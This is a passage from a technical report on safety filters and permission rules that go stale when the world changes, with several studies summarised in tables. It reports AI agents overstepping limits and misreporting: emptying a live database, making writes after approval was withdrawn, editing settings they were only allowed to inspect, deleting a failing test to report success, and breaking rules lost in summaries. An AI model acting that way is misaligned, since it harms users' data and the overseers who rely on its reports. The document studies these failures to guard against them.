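Gaps in the training data can also cause false permissions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data included no examples of a car entering a forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place.

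Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe. It trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. On familiar data they should mostly agree, and if the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the state as a failure. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions:

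| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures but still failed in a fifth of the attempts. It sets its threshold by conformal calibration on familiar data only, which limits how often the filter wrongly flags a familiar situation but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations.

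The networks can also all be wrong in the same way. In the test with the slippery patch described earlier, Cao and Bansal found that UNISafe's networks disagreed no more on the patch than off it. They had all learned from the same data, in which the car never slipped, so they made the same wrong prediction.

Another filter, ACoFi, uses recent errors in the predicted safety of actions to adjust the threshold at which the safe controller takes over. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, describe its guarantee as soft because it limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong over the long run. On the slippery patch, ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps because it compares two learned safety estimates from the same faulty world model, and the two agreed.

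Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state inferred from the next camera image. Their filter draws a region around the next predicted state, finds the lowest safety value in it, and intervenes based on that value. Adaptive conformal inference sets the size of the region. With a target miss rate of 20% and the parameters they used, each inferred state that falls outside the region lowers an internal threshold by 0.04, which widens the next region, and each one that falls inside raises the threshold by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one state in five falls outside.

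This method doesn't need exchangeable errors, but it controls only the average miss rate. With these settings, the miss rate over 100 steps could be as high as 37%, and all the misses could come when the robot is near an obstacle. On the real robot arm, the researchers also capped the size of the region, using data from 30 earlier runs. With the cap, the theorem limits misses to 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks over time, and this limit is guaranteed for only 75% of runs. The practical results were much better than this suggests. With old camera images, the method saved twice as many throws as the best of the other filters.

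Comparing predictions with observations can't reveal something that the latent state leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tests this with a ball in a simulated maze, where a block appears in a different place each time. The block is visible in the camera images, but the world model's latent state doesn't record it. The filter, calibrated to accept 2% of dangerous actions, accepted 1.8% overall but 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate was still low because most of the dangerous actions involved walls.

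The same filter also refused 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached 39% of its reachable goals, compared with 72% without a filter. A filter using a separate network trained only to recognise danger did much better. It accepted 2.9% of the dangerous actions caused by the block and refused 16% of safe ones, and a version of it let the ball reach 72% of its goals. A designer should therefore ask for the miss rate for each type of hazard as well as the average.

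### A fixed limit around a learned constraint

A learned constraint is itself a model, so it can be wrong from the start or become outdated. It may then permit an action that a simple fixed rule would have blocked. One answer is to keep the fixed rule as well and enforce both, as with the old and new boundaries after an update:

h = min(h_fixed, h_learned)

With a fixed limit in place, the learned part can tighten the constraint but never loosen it beyond that limit. Suppose the fixed rule requires a car to keep 30 m of clear road ahead, its stopping distance on a dry road. If the learned part wrongly sets the distance at 12 m, the car still keeps 30 m. But if the road is wet and the car needs 55 m, the fixed rule doesn't help when the learned part sets 35 m, because 35 m already satisfies it. Raising the fixed limit to 55 m would cover this error, but the car would then have to keep 55 m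 on dry roads too.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. They use a shield, a safety filter that software derives from a written list of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the agent. If an observation contradicts an assumption, the software weakens that assumption. It then checks whether the agent can still meet every guarantee and, if not, weakens some of the guarantees.

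One test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and must not run out of oxygen. The researchers made the oxygen run out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. A shield based on the old rate failed in every evaluation. The adaptive shield kept the oxygen rule, gave up some of the goals of reaching divers, and never ran out of oxygen. The test didn't include a version that was free to weaken the oxygen rule, so it doesn't show how much protecting that rule contributed.

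A second test shows why a designer has to protect such rules explicitly. A mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original list assumed that high water and methane would never occur together. When they did, the software weakened the first rule so that high water required the pump to run only if there was no methane. Georgescu and colleagues report perfect compliance, but they measured it against the repaired rules, so leaving the pump off when there was both high water and methane didn't count as a violation. The software made this choice itself, though most engineers would probably have made the same one. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, software could "repair" a list by replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true", which permits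 everything.

Two theoretical designs put fixed limits around an adaptive part in other ways. *LBA-CBF* (2026) starts with a fixed set of models of how a robot might move and discards those that predict badly, except at its most cautious setting, where it keeps them all. Its guarantee holds only if the set includes a model that represents the real safety constraint well enough and the filter does not discard that model. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) enforces safety on a known reference model, while an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow it. The filter adds a margin for the difference between the model and the machine, so the designer needs a reliable upper limit on that difference.

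Neither of Tomashevskiy's driving studies tested the adaptive and fixed constraints together, because the adaptive constraint replaced the fixed one. A direct test would give the learned part the wrong context, then count collisions with and without the fixed constraint. Until someone does this, the case for combining them rests mostly on the logic of the formula, which is sound only if the fixed constraint doesn't depend on the learned model. A minimum distance measured by a separate range sensor would meet this condition, but one calculated from the latent state that the learned model uses would not.

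A fixed outer limit also can't stop the learned part from becoming too strict. In Cao and Bansal's simulations, UNISafe classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Their own filter avoids this because the cap on its region limits how cautious it can become, but it doesn't cover prediction errors larger than the cap.

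## Rules for software agents when the things they name change

A permission rule for a software agent depends on a world model, just as a surgical boundary does, even if the model is only a name in a list. Suppose a company has a database that customers use, db-1, and a copy for tests, db-2. An engineer forbids the company's software agent to write to db-1, because a wrong write could corrupt customers' records. The rule applies to db-1 because customers use it, but the software that enforces the rule stores only the name.

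In a switchover a few weeks later, the company moves its customers to db-2 and keeps db-1 for tests, but nobody edits the rule.

| Agent's action | Before the switchover | After the switchover |
|---|---|---|
| Write to db-1 | Blocked, and dangerous | Blocked, but harmless (false refusal) |
| Write to db-2 | Allowed, and harmless | Allowed, but dangerous (false permission) |

The rule is now wrong about both databases, and one error can lead to the other. If the agent has to clear test data and finds db-1 blocked, db-2 is the obvious place to try next.

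### Estimating how many rules are out of date

A company can estimate how many of its rules are stale from how often their targets change and how often somebody reviews them. Suppose each rule's target changes on average every 30 days and somebody reviews every rule once a week. The chance that a target has changed within t days of the last review is

1 − e^(−t/30)

Just before the next review, at t = 7, this is 21%. The average over the week is

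1 − (30/7) × (1 − e^(−7/30)) ≈ 11%

With 200 rules, about 22 are stale on average, and about 42 are stale just before the review. Daily reviews would cut the average to about 3.

This assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, that every change makes the rule wrong, and that the reviewer finds and corrects every stale rule. But changes often come in groups. If a company renames 50 servers in one afternoon, 50 rules can go stale together, even if the long-run average is still 22. Reviewers also miss some stale rules. The 30 days is an example, and a company can replace it with a figure from its own change logs.

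The estimate counts stale rules but doesn't measure the harm they cause. A stale rule about a database that no agent uses does no damage, while one about a busy database can permit hundreds of wrong writes in an hour.

### When a fact changes between reading and acting

An agent's information can go stale within minutes. When an agent built on a language model reads a file, a copy of the file's text goes into the agent's context, which is the text the model receives at each step. If somebody then edits the file, the copy does not change. Programmers call the general problem time-of-check to time-of-use.

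*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this problem in agents. It examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and found that in 56 of them the agent reads something and later acts as if it had not changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on the subject.

*When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the models Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Rapoport works for Backslash Security, which sells security software for such agents, so these are a vendor's own tests. In each run the agent read a setting, the setting changed without any announcement, and the agent then got a routine job that depended on it.

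| What changed | The error | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody switched login checks on | Wrote live settings with the checks off | 10 of 12 runs | 10 of 12 runs |
| Somebody replaced a leaked secret key | Put the old key in a script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The database moved to a new host | Wrote the old host into the code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| A cleanup script now pointed at the live database | Emptied the live database | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

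None of the matched control runs, which left out the change, wrote a wrong value. Twelve runs are too few to give precise rates, but enough to show that the errors were common.

The cleanup script case closely resembles the db-1 example. The agent had read that the script would clear the development database, but a switch to another version of the code then made the same script clear the production database. In seven of the twelve runs, Opus reread the setting just before acting and stopped. In the other five, it emptied the database and then restored it, which was possible only because the "database" was a small text file with a saved earlier version. As Rapoport points out, a person who approves the command sees the script's name, not the database it will clear.

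Academic studies with tighter controls found similar errors. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5 had to book clinic appointments whose location changed after the agent had seen it. The agent got 0 of 16 bookings right with no extra information, 2 of 16 with a reminder and a link to the current record, and 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location. It followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder. The 15 successes show that the task was possible, but the study included no clinic test in which nothing changed and the page showed nothing extra, so the 0 of 16 doesn't show exactly how much the change hurt performance.

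In a second task, the agents approved insurance claims under a limit that had changed. Opus 5 rechecked the limit every time and got all ten claims right, with or without the current policy on the page. Sonnet 5 got nine right with the policy on the page and one without it. The instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to recheck. A designer therefore can't assume a model will recheck in one task because it did in another.

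In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) compared ways to correct old text in an agent's context. They gave each of three models 40 questions about a set of files and changed a relevant file just after the model had read it. When no file changed, every model answered all 40 correctly.

| Help for the agent | Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
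| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required look at the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software that replaces or removes the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

After an alert, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it read the file again, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Replacing the old text avoids relying on the agent to reread the file, though Liu and colleagues' software detects only edits made with one particular tool. It also doesn't correct plans or summaries the agent has already based on the old text.

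These studies changed facts about the world, while *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also changed the agent's permission. Five models carried out 18 tasks under instructions that allowed a write only while its approval, and the conditions for that approval, still held. After the agent began preparing the write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised write.

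| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool to check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety system refused the rest. The "no signal" column partly reflects the design, since in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have found out about the change, but most models still went ahead in more than half of them. The status tool helped GPT because GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12.

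Agents therefore handle a change much better when software notifies them of it than when they have to look for it. But even an immediate notice doesn't help if the change happens after the agent last looks, so the service that carries out the write needs to check for changes itself.

### Checking at the moment of action

The simplest remedy is to read the fact again just before acting on it. In the database example, the enforcing software would look up which database customers are using each time the agent asks to write. Rapoport also recommends rereading, and suggests that people approve what a command will affect, such as "clear the production database", instead of the command's name.

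Ordinary software should make the comparison, because a model can fail to detect a change even when its input shows it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests how agents explore changing environments. In 36% of the relevant episodes, the agents gave the same description before and after a change.

When an agent's check shows that a stored fact is out of date, the agent should also correct the stored fact. In a case from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the folder for some deliveries changed without notice. GPT-5.5 later rechecked, corrected the folder in its notes and left the valid entries alone. It then used the corrected note for five more deliveries. If it had corrected only the current delivery, the next one could have gone wrong in the same way.

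Some delay always remains between the check and the action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that an agent using a web browser cannot check a page and act on it in one step, and the model may spend seconds deciding what to do while the page keeps changing. Lilienthal and Hong shortened the delay by fusing pairs of tools, so the model no longer had to interpret the result of the check before acting. In their tests on a messaging system, the average delay fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

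If a target changes at random every 30 days on average, the chance that it changes during a two-hour delay between the check and the write is about 1 in 360. For a delay of 1.7 seconds, it is about 1 in 1.5 million. Moving the check from the start of a job to just before the write therefore removes nearly all the risk from rare, unrelated changes. The short delay that remains matters much more when several agents work on the same records, because they can change a record many times a minute.

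### Making a write conditional

A conditional write closes the remaining gap for a single record. The service gives each record a version number that goes up with every change. An agent that has read version 7 sends its write with the condition "only if this is still version 7". The service checks the version and makes the change in one indivisible step, so the record can't change in between. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that share permission to buy a limited number of items. The system has to check the remaining number and reserve an item in one step, or both agents could reserve the last one.

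The condition detects only changes to what the version number covers. Santos-Grueiro tested a service that checked the version of a support ticket but not the approval to change it. When the owner withdrew the approval and the ticket stayed at version 7, the write still went through in all 15 runs. The switchover causes the same problem because the customer records in db-2 may be identical before and after it. A condition on their version would then pass even though db-2 is now live. The condition has to cover the record of which database is live.

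A version number on the rules has a similar weakness. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that stamps each permission with the version of the authority behind it and rejects the permission if that version is no longer current. This stops an agent from using an old copy of a rule that has since changed. But the switchover doesn't change the rule about db-1, so the rule's version is still current and the check passes. For the check to catch this, the switchover itself has to raise the version number.

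Making the step indivisible is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the record. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact write, and the other service uses it up as it makes the change. This stopped the unauthorised writes in every test where a separate recheck had failed. But the reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval before then.

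Conditional writes also cause false refusals. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one write in 16 succeeded, because it changed the version that the other 15 depended on. In other tests, a change to a part of the record that the agent had never read blocked its write. Giving each fact its own version number reduces such refusals, but the designer must then know which facts each permission depends on.

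### Letting permissions expire

Expiring permissions, like age-based margins, reflect the idea that older information deserves less trust. If permission to write to db-2 lasts an hour, it can stay wrong for at most an hour after a switchover.

An agent making ten writes a minute could make 600 wrong writes before a one-hour permission ran out. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the permission's lifetime. A limit on the number of uses avoids this. An agent that must renew its permission after every five writes can make at most five wrong ones before renewing it, however fast it works.

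Renewal helps only if it includes a fresh check of the target. People who constantly have to renew permissions may stop checking what they approve, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that they also start to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. Very short lifetimes can also block legitimate work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests on a busy desktop computer, nearly every permission that lasted a tenth of a second expired before a write could use it. With a one-second lifetime, about 99% of writes to separate records succeeded.

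Letting a prohibition expire automatically is dangerous. If the ban on writing to db-1 lapses after 30 days, the agent gains access even though nobody has checked whether db-1 is still live. A ban should therefore stay in force past its expiry date until somebody renews it or has evidence that it can be lifted.

### Naming a property instead of a thing

The engineer could instead have forbidden writes to "any live database". When db-2 replaces db-1 as the live database, this rule applies to db-2 and no longer to db-1, without an edit.

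The software still has to find out which databases are live. A label that somebody sets by hand can go stale just as the name did, but it is still an improvement when many rules share it, because one correction updates them all. Having the switchover program set the label as part of the move is better, because then nobody can do one without the other. Better still, the software can check where customers' traffic is going, which doesn't depend on a label. A new database with no label should count as live until somebody checks it, and both databases should count as live during the switchover.

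The rule and the action must also refer to the same thing at the same time. In Rapoport's tests, Sonnet never put the old secret key in a script. In eight of the 12 runs it wrote a script that looks up the current key each time the script runs, and in the other four it wrote no script. Looking up the key at run time was safe, but a run-time lookup caused the damage in the cleanup test, where the script looked up its target when it ran while the agent relied on what it had read earlier. The enforcing software should look up the target once, check that it isn't live, and pass that exact target to the script.

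A property can also be too broad. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents that handled two pieces of data of the same type, one they had to pass on and one they had to withhold. A filter that recognised only the data's type blocked most of the forbidden data, but no run achieved both aims. When the software also identified each piece of data and enforced its permission, about 99% of runs achieved both. Similarly, a ban on writing to any live database would stop an agent whose job is to update customers' addresses. That agent needs an exception that names a particular table, and the table can change.

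### Rules that lose their force

A rule can also fail because it no longer reaches the agent that acts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. They define it as a safety-critical constraint's loss of "operational force" while several agents work on a task. They describe five overlapping forms:

- **Memory:** a summary turns "do not delete outside auth", a folder of login code, into "clean up irrelevant files".
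- **Authority:** one agent lets another inspect some settings, and the other agent ends up editing them.
- **Information flow:** a secret key appears in a message between agents, although the final answer doesn't contain it.
- **Accountability:** a log records that an agent deleted a file, but not what authorised the deletion.
- **Optimisation:** an agent deletes a failing test so that it can report success.

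The proposed remedy is to keep each rule outside the agents' conversation, with an identity, a version, a scope and an expiry date. Software would check every critical action against the current rules and record the reason for its decision. An agent that delegates a task could pass on no more authority than it has.

Li and colleagues tried part of this on 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems that handled sensitive data. Forbidden data appeared in 27% of the final outputs and 69% of the runs' internal messages. Filtering the final output cut the 27% to 3% but left the internal messages unchanged. Also checking messages and shared memory cut the share of runs with any leak from 69% to 6%. The runs had already finished, so the agents could not react to the checks. The test covered only information flow and record-keeping, so it gives no evidence that the system would stop rules from being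 lost in memory or delegation.

An agent can also lose a rule from memory. When its context gets too long, most systems replace the context with a summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule and later a request that would break it. None of the models broke the rule while it was in the context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. For 81 of the runs with compaction, Chen had other models judge whether the summary had kept the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary had kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Putting the rule back after each compaction reduced violations to zero.

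The effect was much larger for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on writing to db-1, which no model could infer without being told, than for general safety norms that models already follow. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that more rules are also lost as summaries are repeated. On long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

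A stale rule fails in the opposite way. After the switchover, every agent may remember the ban on db-1 and obey it exactly. Restoring the rule after each summary would only preserve the mistake. Software that enforces the rule outside the model protects the rule from bad summaries, but doesn't stop it from going stale after a switchover.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose a coordinating agent starts with "don't write to db-1, because it is live", and a summary shortens this to "don't write to db-1". An agent that receives the short version has no reason to check whether the rule still applies when it learns of the switchover. A summary can also turn "db-2 is safe for today's test" into "db-2 is safe". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study in which memory systems kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations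 of system and model. In another study it cites, memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed.

As a rough estimate of the combined effect, suppose that 11% of rules are stale and that a summary drops a third of all rules, independently of whether they are stale. About 59% of the rules would then be both current and still in the agent's context.

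Tsai and colleagues propose that household robots store each restriction with its object and the evidence for lifting it. This also suits software agents. The rule about the databases could read: "Do not write to the live database, which was db-1 on 3 March according to the customer routing table. Check the table before every write." The enforcing software can use the table to find the current target, and a reviewer can see from the date how old the name is. If the table is unavailable, the rule should block writes to both databases.

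## Deciding when to stop, and testing before approval

When nobody can correct an outdated model in time, the system needs a fallback, a response that the designer chose in advance. The surgical tool may already be inside the patient, or the car may be in moving traffic, and a bad fallback can do more harm than the action it replaces. The fallback therefore needs as much testing as the constraint.

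### Choosing a fallback

A system that can no longer trust its model has five main choices.

| Fallback | When it helps | What it relies on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing is moving towards the agent | Brakes, or another way to hold position | The agent blocks others, or falls over |
| Retreat | The agent has just left a safe place | A clear way back | Something has moved into the way |
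| Slow down | Sensors can confirm a short distance | Enough time to react at the lower speed | A slow action does as much harm as a fast one |
| Continue with fewer permissions | Some of the work doesn't depend on the outdated part | Knowing which part is outdated | The error affects the remaining work too |
| Hand over to a person | The person has better information | A quick answer | Many agents ask for help at once |

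A robot can sometimes slow down instead of stopping. Or's warehouse robot could confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, too little to stop from 1.2 m/s. At 1 m/s it needs 0.76 m, so it could carry on at that speed. Slowing down wouldn't help a software agent writing to the wrong database, because each write does the same damage at any speed. That agent could be restricted to read-only access.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, describes three categories of stop from an international standard for machinery: cutting the power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power left on. If a robot arm is holding up a patient's leg, cutting the power could make it drop the leg.

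*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, therefore separates withdrawing a machine's authority from physically stopping it. The arm could immediately lose its permission to start new movements but keep holding the leg until a nurse takes the weight.

Eide and Holt also propose that a robot should move to a safe state immediately if it suddenly leaves the conditions it was certified for. If the conditions drift gradually, they propose certifying the robot again, or revising the list of permitted conditions, without reducing its authority. That is too lenient for a hard constraint, because certification can take weeks and the robot would keep its full permissions while the evidence for them was out of date. A designer should restrict the affected actions until the new certification is complete.

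### When stopping is dangerous

A legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, according to *Physical AI*. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in the lane is usually unsafe, and the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop.

A driverless car's fallback aims for a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that the risk in this condition can still be too high to count as safe.

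*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that caused trouble by stopping. In 2026, after a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, one reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car by hand. During severe weather there in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. These cases show that a car can avoid a collision and still endanger people who need the road. The collection doesn't count stops that caused no trouble, so it can't show how often stopping does harm.

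Handing over to a person has limits too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which raised concerns about cars losing contact with remote staff.

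A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, 200 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car will wait five minutes for an answer. A test with a single car requesting help would not reveal this. The designer has to test the handover with as many simultaneous requests as one change could cause, and specify what each car does while it waits.

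Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also makes the cars depend on another record that somebody has to keep up to date.

### A fallback that shares the faulty model

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an investigation Cruise had commissioned.

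| Time after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to a slipping wheel by starting to bring the car to a halt |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

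The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 m, at up to 7.7 mph. Its fallback was to pull over, which might have been reasonable after a minor side impact. But the software chose that fallback using the same mistaken model of the scene, in which nobody was under the car. The car stopped early because it detected a slipping wheel, which it could measure without knowing where the pedestrian was. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

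Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car establish where everybody is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. The car's model in this case was wrong within seconds, but a map that is hours out of date can make a fallback fail in the same way. If the map wrongly shows an aisle as clear, a robot that uses it to plan its retreat may back into the obstacle it was supposed to avoid.

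Suppose the map misses 2% of obstacles. If the fallback uses a separate sensor that also misses 2%, and the sensor's errors are independent of the map's, both miss the same obstacle only 0.04% of the time. If the fallback reads the map instead, it misses the same 2% and adds no protection against that error.

A useful fallback therefore needs either its own source of information, such as a bumper switch, or a limit that needs no information, such as a mechanical stop on a needle. Going back to an earlier version of the software provides neither. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of robots that update their own software, notes that an earlier version can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

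### Checking the agent, monitor and backup together

Zhou and colleagues argue that when the policy (the part that chooses actions), the monitor or the backup controller changes, all three should be checked together. The check should cover detection errors, response delays, and whether recovery is still possible.

Suppose a monitor applies the brakes of Or's warehouse robot whenever an obstacle is within 1 m. The robot needs 0.75 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, so it stops before reaching the obstacle. An update then lets the robot drive at 1.8 m/s. The monitor and brakes haven't changed, so both would pass their old tests. But the robot now needs 1.46 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s.

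Zhou and colleagues also warn that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. For example, a worn floor might increase a robot's alarms from five a week to 20. If staff raise the threshold until the count returns to five, it looks normal, but the robot slides further before the monitor reacts.

Accident counts can also hide a decline. If a filter blocks all 50 dangerous actions that an agent proposes in a day, the agent has the same accident record as one that proposes none. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the actions an agent proposes to be logged separately from those it carries out. A rise in dangerous proposals is a warning even if the filter blocks them all.

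Their third point is that the guarantee doesn't cover an abrupt change beyond the assumed limits. If a proof assumes that friction can fall by at most 20%, it doesn't cover an oil spill that cuts friction in half. The designer should state the limit next to the guarantee, then test just beyond that limit to see whether the fallback still reduces the harm.

These recommendations come from a survey, and Zhou and colleagues found little evidence on whether a robot stays safe when it repeatedly revises how it improves itself. The braking example shows why the joint check is worth doing even for a single update.

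### Testing with deliberate changes

The most direct test is to change the world without telling the agent.

1. Fix the versions of the agent, world model, monitor and fallback, including every threshold.
2. Choose changes from the list of assumptions, in several sizes and at several speeds. For a surgical robot, a tester could move an artificial nerve by 1, 2, 4 or 8 mm, either suddenly, over a minute or over half an hour. Movement towards the tool tests for false permissions, and movement away tests for false refusals.
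3. Record the true position with an instrument that the agent can't read.
4. Include runs without any change, to count false alarms.
5. Log every proposed action, every decision and every action the agent carried out, with times. Then compare the log with the true record.

The tester can calculate four results from the log:

| Result | Calculation |
|---|---|
| False permission rate | Dangerous actions allowed, divided by dangerous actions proposed |
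| False refusal rate | Safe actions blocked, divided by safe actions proposed |
| Detection delay | Time or number of actions from when the model became invalid until the alarm |
| Actions on an invalid model | Actions carried out from when the model became invalid until the fallback took effect |

For a gradual change, the model becomes invalid when its error first exceeds the margin. The last two results differ because the agent may keep acting after the alarm.

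In the database example, suppose the company moves its customers from db-1 to db-2 during a test. The agent then requests 60 writes to db-2, which is now live, and 40 to db-1, where writes are now harmless. The alarm comes after 25 requests and the fallback takes effect after 30. By then the old rule has allowed 18 writes to db-2 and blocked 12 to db-1.

If the fallback blocks all writes, the false permission rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%, and the false refusal rate is 100%. If the fallback checks the live database before each write, the false refusal rate falls to 30%. Reporting only false permissions would hide this difference.

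The error rate also depends on which requests the tester counts. If the agent had made 10,000 correct writes before the switchover, a tester who divided the 18 wrong writes by all the requests would report a rate below 0.2%.

### What EmbodiedGovBench found

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot control systems in simulated homes, using five groups of 25 scenarios. In the drift group, the test software degraded a sensor, added a delay or changed one of the robot's abilities partway through a task. About 30% of these scenarios included a second change.

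| System | Changes detected | Changes adapted to | Violation score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the most feasible action | 84% | 84% | 0 | 100% |
| Aims only to finish the task | 56% | 56% | 0.24 | 100% |
| Writes its own control code | 88% | 56% | 0.40 | 100% |
| Has explicit checks for permissions and drift | 88% | 88% | 0 | 88% |

The system that wrote its own code detected as many changes as the one with explicit checks, but it adapted to far fewer and had the worst violation score. A detection rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester also records what the system does after detecting a change. Task completion would have been even more misleading, because the only system in this group that failed any tasks tied for the best violation score.

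In another group of scenarios, a capability's version changed mid-task, sometimes with new permissions. This resembles the problem of a rule that no longer fits its target. The system with explicit checks detected every change and violated no permissions. The system that aimed only to finish the task detected 40% of the changes and had a permission violation rate of 50%.

The benchmark covers only part of the test described above. Qin and colleagues list detection delay and invalid continued execution among their measures, but their drift results include neither. They don't report false refusals directly. Across all 125 scenarios, the system with explicit checks completed 69.6% of tasks, compared with 89.6% for the one that aimed only to finish. Some of that gap must come from correct refusals, since about a fifth of the scenarios contained a dilemma, such as two contradictory rules.

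The paper also gives two drift detection rates for the code-writing system, 40% in the text and 88% in the results table. It describes the violation score as a count of violations in one passage and of interventions in another. Each group is also small, so if 88% means 22 of 25 changes, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%. Qin and colleagues state that nobody has yet shown that a good score predicts fewer incidents in real use.

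### How many trials are enough

Even a test without a single violation leaves some doubt. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials | Upper limit with no violations | Upper limit with one violation |
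|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

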